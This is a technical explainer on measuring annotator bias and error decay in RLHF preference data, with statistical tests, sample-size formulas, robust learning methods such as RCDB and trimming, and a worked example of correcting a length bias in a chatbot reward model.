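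In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under prolonged psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. They predict that this preference strengthens as annotators see more distressing material. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but no direct evidence from people who compare model answers. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and testing the prediction about exposure would require annotators' individual records, which companies keep private.

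Such an effect could be large enough to matter. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability of choosing the reassuring answer by 15 percentage points in those, the overall probability rises by 3 points. From a starting point of 50%, this equals a shift of 0.12 in utility. If strain builds up until it affects 40% of labels, the shift doubles to 0.24. Collecting more labels doesn't average out this shift, because the error is systematic.

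Even if an audit confirmed that annotators' preferences had shifted, the shift would not necessarily be an error. A strained annotator may understand better than a rested one what a distressed user wants to hear, although that may not be what helps the user. The developer would still have to decide whose judgement the model should learn from.

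## How to test for decay and choose a method

A project can measure whether its annotators' errors shrink over time, provided it plans the test before labelling starts. The result affects the choice of learning method, because a method that suits shrinking errors can do badly when errors persist or preferences change.

### Designing the test

The project mixes gold items and repeated comparisons into each annotator's ordinary work, from the first label to the last. Gold items measure accuracy, and repeats measure consistency. The order should be random, so that late items are no harder than early ones. When some workers' accuracy fell, Mou and colleagues checked how other workers had done on the same pictures. The others had stayed accurate, so harder pictures could not explain the fall.

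The interval between a comparison and its repeat should stay the same throughout, because people match their earlier answers less often as the interval grows. Annotators should get feedback on gold items only if it will be a normal part of the job. Otherwise, the feedback could cause an improvement that looks like an effect of practice.

A test for decay should measure time by the number of labels each annotator has completed, written n below, rather than by the project's total. It should also keep the results of annotators who leave and compare each annotator with their own earlier work. In *Predicting Next Label Quality*, Jung, Park and Lease (2014) studied the ordered answers of 63 crowd workers, some of whom improved while others got worse. They excluded anyone with fewer than 20 labels, which suited their aim of predicting the next label of people likely to continue, but the same cutoff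 in a test for decay would exclude many of the annotators who leave early.

Accuracy should be reported separately for each stage of the work, because a running average lags behind current accuracy. An annotator who gets 80% of her first 500 gold items right and 95% of the next 500 finishes with a running average of 87.5%.

### Separating bias from noise

The project can then fit the model

P(first option) = σ(λ(n)·gap + b(n)),

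where λ(n) is the scale after n labels and b(n) is the bias, in units of utility. The bias has a meaning only if "first" does. To test for a bias towards long answers, for example, the project counts the longer answer as the first option. The longer answer should be correct in half of the gold items and the shorter one in the other half, with similar gaps in both halves.

Suppose annotators pick the longer answer 88.1% of the time when it is correct and 37.8% of the time when it is wrong. These shares equal σ(2) and σ(−0.5), so λ·gap is 1.25 and b is 0.75. The overall error rate is 24.9%. If the bias disappeared and λ stayed the same, the error rate would fall only to 22.3%. A project that tracked only the error rate could easily miss that a large bias had disappeared.

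The gap for a gold item is usually unknown, so the model can only estimate the product λ·gap. If every stage uses the same mix of gold items, any change in the product comes from λ. b(n) matters more than λ because a low λ cannot reverse a preference. The project can compare four curves for b(n).

| Curve | b(n) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | b₀ | Practice does not change the bias |
| Power law | A·n^(−k) | The bias decays to zero, with ρ = 1 − k |
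| Power law with a floor | A·n^(−k) + f | The bias falls but settles at f |
| Fall followed by a rise | A·n^(−k) + D·n | Annotators learn, then tire or become careless |

Each annotator needs their own parameters, because an average of differently shaped curves can look like a power law. Curves with more parameters always fit past data at least as well as simpler curves that are special cases of them. A fairer comparison is to fit all four curves to the first 70% of each annotator's record and see which best predicts the rest.

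Jung and colleagues' model instead estimates an annotator's long-run accuracy directly. A hidden skill level x determines the probability of a correct answer, σ(x), and after each label x moves to c + φx plus a random shock. If φ is between −1 and 1, x settles around c/(1 − φ). With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, x settles around 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73.1%. With φ in this range, the model always has an error floor above zero, so a good fit is not evidence that the annotator has one.

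### When there are no gold answers

For questions of taste, a project has to rely on indirect measurements.

| Measurement | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a comparison in the same layout | Whether answers become steadier | Whether they are right |
| Repeating it with the options swapped | A bias towards one position | Biases about content |
| Repeating it with empty padding added to one answer | A bias towards length | Which original answer was better |
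| Comparing annotators with one another | Errors peculiar to one person | Errors they all share |
| Asking annotators to review old labels | What they prefer now | What they preferred then |

Swapping the positions of two options lets a project measure position bias without knowing which option is better. If an annotator picks A 73.1% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, her perceived gap is 0.5 and her bias towards the left is also 0.5. The project can track that bias over thousands of labels, but this can only show that position bias fades. Biases that nobody thought to test may remain, so without gold answers a project can't verify that total corruption decays.

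### How many gold labels it takes

To detect a fall in the error rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a project needs about

(1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent gold labels at each stage, where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 20% to 15%, that is about 900 early labels and 900 late ones. A fall to 10% takes only about 200 at each stage, but a fall to 19% takes about 25,000.

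Labels from the same person are not fully independent. If 45 annotators each answer 20 gold items at both stages, the project gets the 900 labels it needs per stage. Stable differences between annotators cancel out because the same people appear in both stages, but differences in how much they improve still add noise. If individual changes have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the project needs about 77 annotators instead of 45.

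Testing one annotator alone is much harder. With 100 gold answers from each half of her work, the project could reliably detect a drop in her error rate from 20% only if the rate fell to about 6%.

### Fixing C and ρ in advance

Even a large test cannot rule out an error floor. Suppose 900 late gold labels have an error rate of 15% and the estimated bias is zero. The 95% confidence interval for the bias still runs from about −0.18 to 0.18. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 12,000 gold labels, and a smaller floor could still go undetected.

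A project also has to fix both C and ρ before seeing the data, or it can't test the claim that error decays. For any finite record and any ρ, some C is large enough to satisfy the definition. An annotator with a constant bias of 0.3 over 1,000 labels, for example, satisfies it with ρ = ½ and C = 9.5, since 9.5/√1,000 is about 0.3. If the project fixes C = 1 and ρ = ½ in advance, the cap after 1,000 labels is 0.03, and a measured bias between 0.12 and 0.48 refutes the claim.

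Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an average over the gold items can miss a brief lapse or a bias on unusual pairs.

### Matching the pattern to a method

| Pattern | Suitable response | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stable random noise | An ordinary preference model | Nothing more, or the flip rate if labels flip at random |
| Early bias that ends | Training, or discarding the first labels | When the bias ends |
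| Verified decay towards zero | A method tuned to the decay, such as RoSMID | ρ and the number of rounds |
| Systematic error of unknown timing | A corruption-robust method | A limit on how many labels are wrong |
| Changing preferences | Discounting old labels, or detecting changes | Often the amount of change |
| Fall followed by a rise | Shorter sessions, or less reliance on tired annotators | When performance declines |

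Discarding early labels is worthwhile only if enough labels remain. Suppose a bias of 0.5 affects the first 10% of the labels on a pair, which shifts the estimated gap by about 0.05. With 100 labels, the standard error from choice noise is about 0.2, and discarding the ten biased labels raises the typical total error slightly. With 1,600 labels, the standard error is only about 0.05, and discarding the biased labels cuts the typical total error from 0.071 to 0.053.

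Mou and colleagues built a system for annotators who tire, which decides case by case whether to use the person's answer or a program's. It learns how the person's accuracy usually changes during a session and updates that estimate from their recent record. In a test with a simulated expert who warmed up and then tired, the system raised overall accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5%. It needs a way to verify some of the person's answers later, so it suits factual labels better than matters of taste.

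### What a wrong ρ costs

RoSMID's learning rate depends on the assumed ρ, so a guess that is too high or too low can weaken its guarantee. Suppose the true ρ is 0.75 and there are 100,000 rounds. The guarantees in Cheng and colleagues' paper are then as follows, ignoring constants and the number of dimensions.

| Assumed ρ | Guaranteed limit on regret |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 56,000 |
| 0.75 (correct) | 5,600 |
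| 0.9 | 31,600 |

The figures for low guesses come from a result that allows errors at any time, so they may overstate the damage when errors do decay. A designer who is unsure still has reason to guess somewhat high, because a high guess only slows learning, while a low one can remove the guarantee.

### Systematic errors at unknown times

When a project collects labels live and the timing of errors is unpredictable, it can use Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB), an algorithm by Di and colleagues. RCDB assumes that each option has d known features and that utility is a weighted sum of them. C is the largest number of labels an adversary may flip.

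RCDB measures how uncertain it is about each pair's utility gap, given the comparisons it has already seen. It then fits the feature weights to all past labels, giving each label the weight

min(1, α/uncertainty).

With α = 0.1, a label on a familiar kind of pair with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets full weight, and one on an unfamiliar pair with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. RCDB limits the influence of labels on unfamiliar pairs, where a single flip could do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels are false. Each flip can move the estimate by at most about α, measured on the algorithm's uncertainty scale. Di and colleagues set α in proportion to 1/C, so the combined effect of C flips stays bounded however large C is.

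RCDB chooses the pair with the highest total of the two options' estimated utilities plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between them. Its regret is at most of order (d√T + dC)/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible gaps. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate for every link function. With a logistic link, 1/κ is about 9.5 if gaps never exceed 2, but about 405 if they can reach 6. A refined version, RCDB-S, removes the 1/κ factor from the d√T term but not from the dC term, which accounts for flipped labels.

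If C is unknown, the designer has to choose a tolerance. Setting it at √T, which is 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, doesn't worsen the growth rate of regret on clean labels. With more flips than that, the theorem no longer guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

RCDB can't correct an annotator who is always slightly biased, because a lasting bias can easily exceed this limited tolerance for bad labels. With a logistic link, a shift of 0.2 in utility changes a choice probability by at most five percentage points, which is equivalent to at most about 500 flips over 10,000 rounds. The designer could raise the tolerance to cover them, but the number of flips grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and so does the regret bound.

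### Stored datasets and the order of labels

Most preference data for language models sit in stored datasets, where the timing of errors matters less because the comparisons are already fixed. An ordinary preference model adds up a score for each label, and the total is the same in any order. In a live system, an early mistake affects which options the algorithm offers next, and so which labels it receives.

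Shuffling the dataset without saving timestamps destroys the information that a decay-based method needs. After that, only the total amount of corruption matters. With C = 1, ρ = ½ and 10,000 labels, average corruption is at most 0.02, equivalent to changing at most about 0.5% of the labels. A project that saves each annotator's identity and label count can still give later labels more weight, or correct for a bias that changes with experience.

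*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker has altered up to a fraction ε of a stored dataset, at any positions. The method fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, refits the model to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then searches for behaviour that scores well under the fitted rewards. The method doesn't use the order of the data, which it splits at random.

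The protection this gives depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. Ignoring constants and other factors, the loss from corruption is roughly proportional to ε with uniform coverage, and to √ε or ε^(1/4) under weaker conditions. For ε = 1%, these terms are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32.

Trimming can also remove uncorrupted labels. Suppose 100 uncorrupted labels on a single pair split 62 to 38. If the designer assumes that 10% are corrupt, trimming drops ten of the 38 minority labels because they fit worst. The split becomes 62 to 28, and the estimated utility gap rises from 0.49 to 0.80.

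*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that, without looking at the labels, drops the K pairs whose answers differ most in their features, because a flipped label there would affect training most. A softer version only reduces their weight. If the features reflect length, dropping these pairs would remove many of the comparisons where a bias towards long answers does the most harm. But those comparisons may also be the most informative, and when the labels are clean, any K above zero introduces some bias.

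### Preferences that move

If preferences change, the project has to track them, and for stored data it can do this with Son and colleagues' method of discounting older labels. Their theory sets the discount factor at γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B limits the total change in preferences over T time steps. With B = 2, d = 8 and T = 100, γ is 0.95, and the labels from all 100 steps together carry only as much weight as about 20 undiscounted steps.

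Tests on a seven-billion-parameter language model simulated changing preferences by moving gradually from one country's survey answers to another's, or by switching the reward model that produced the labels. For the survey answers, discounting predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for standard methods. The advantage reached 20 percentage points when many preferences had changed shortly before the end. When preferences were stable, discounting did as well as the standard method. These results don't show how fast real annotators' preferences change. The designer also has to know or guess B.

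Live systems can avoid some of that guesswork. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* adapts to an unknown number of important changes in the winning option, defined as the one with the best average chance of beating the others. With K options and L changes over T rounds, its regret is at most of order (LK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For ten options, five changes and 100,000 rounds, that is about 7,900. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) extends the problem to tasks with several steps, where the pair on offer can affect what happens next. Regret still grows as T^(2/3), but it is higher for longer tasks.

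An algorithm can follow change either by steadily discounting old data or by restarting when it detects a change. Recent tests disagree about which works better when change is slow. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) reports that neither periodic nor adaptive restarts beat its weighting method. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), which used a different detector, weighting had 3.4 or 7.3 times as much regret as detection at the slowest rates of change, depending on the type of problem, though it could do better than detection when change was faster. Both papers tested algorithms that receive numerical rewards instead of comparisons, so a project should try both approaches on simulations of its own task.

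*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) includes a check on whether a pair's results have moved too far from its estimated winning probability. The check almost never raises a false alarm if preferences are stable. But it cannot distinguish a change of taste from the end of an early mistake, so a designer still needs gold items or other evidence to decide whether the old labels were once right.

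### One project from test to method

Suppose a company hires 72 people to compare a customer-service chatbot's answers and stores the labels to train a reward model. Each person will supply 2,000 labels, one in ten of them on a gold item. The company suspects a bias towards long answers, so it chooses gold items in which the longer answer is correct exactly half the time. Before work starts, it fixes C = 5 and ρ = ½, counting labels separately for each annotator. These values allow an average bias of up to 0.67 over the first 200 labels, but no more than 0.16 on any label after the first 1,000.

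Twelve people leave after 200 labels. The other 60 produce these results on the gold items.

| Labels | Picked the longer answer when it was right | Picked it when it was wrong | Error rate | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 87.0% | 33.2% | 23.1% | 0.60 |
| 201–1,000 | 85.8% | 23.1% | 18.7% | 0.30 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 86.4% | 20.6% | 17.1% | 0.25 |

The annotators have clearly improved. But the 95% interval for their final bias runs from about 0.18 to 0.32 if the answers are independent, which is above the cap, so the company rejects its decay assumption. The company had to fix C before the test because raising it to 10 afterwards would have let the assumption pass. A power law with a floor predicts the later answers best.

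The 12 people who left had an average bias of 1.1. Including them would have raised the first-stage average from 0.60 to about 0.68, and their departure would then have looked like extra learning.

The company discards everyone's first 200 labels, which removes 10% of the labels from those who stayed. It is then better to correct the remaining bias directly than to use a trimming method, because the company already knows the bias's direction and approximate size, and trimming is meant for errors in unknown places. If the company did use trimming, it could assume that up to 6% of the remaining labels are wrong, since a bias of 0.25 changes a choice probability by at most 6.25 percentage points.

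To correct for the length bias, the company adds 0.25 to the longer answer's utility while fitting an ordinary preference model to the labels, then leaves that term out when the model scores new answers. The company has to estimate the 0.25 from the gold items, because estimating it from the ordinary labels would also remove any genuine preference for longer answers. Finally, it tests the reward model on fresh gold items. If the model still makes more mistakes when the shorter answer is correct, the correction was too small or the bias on ordinary comparisons differs from the bias on gold items.
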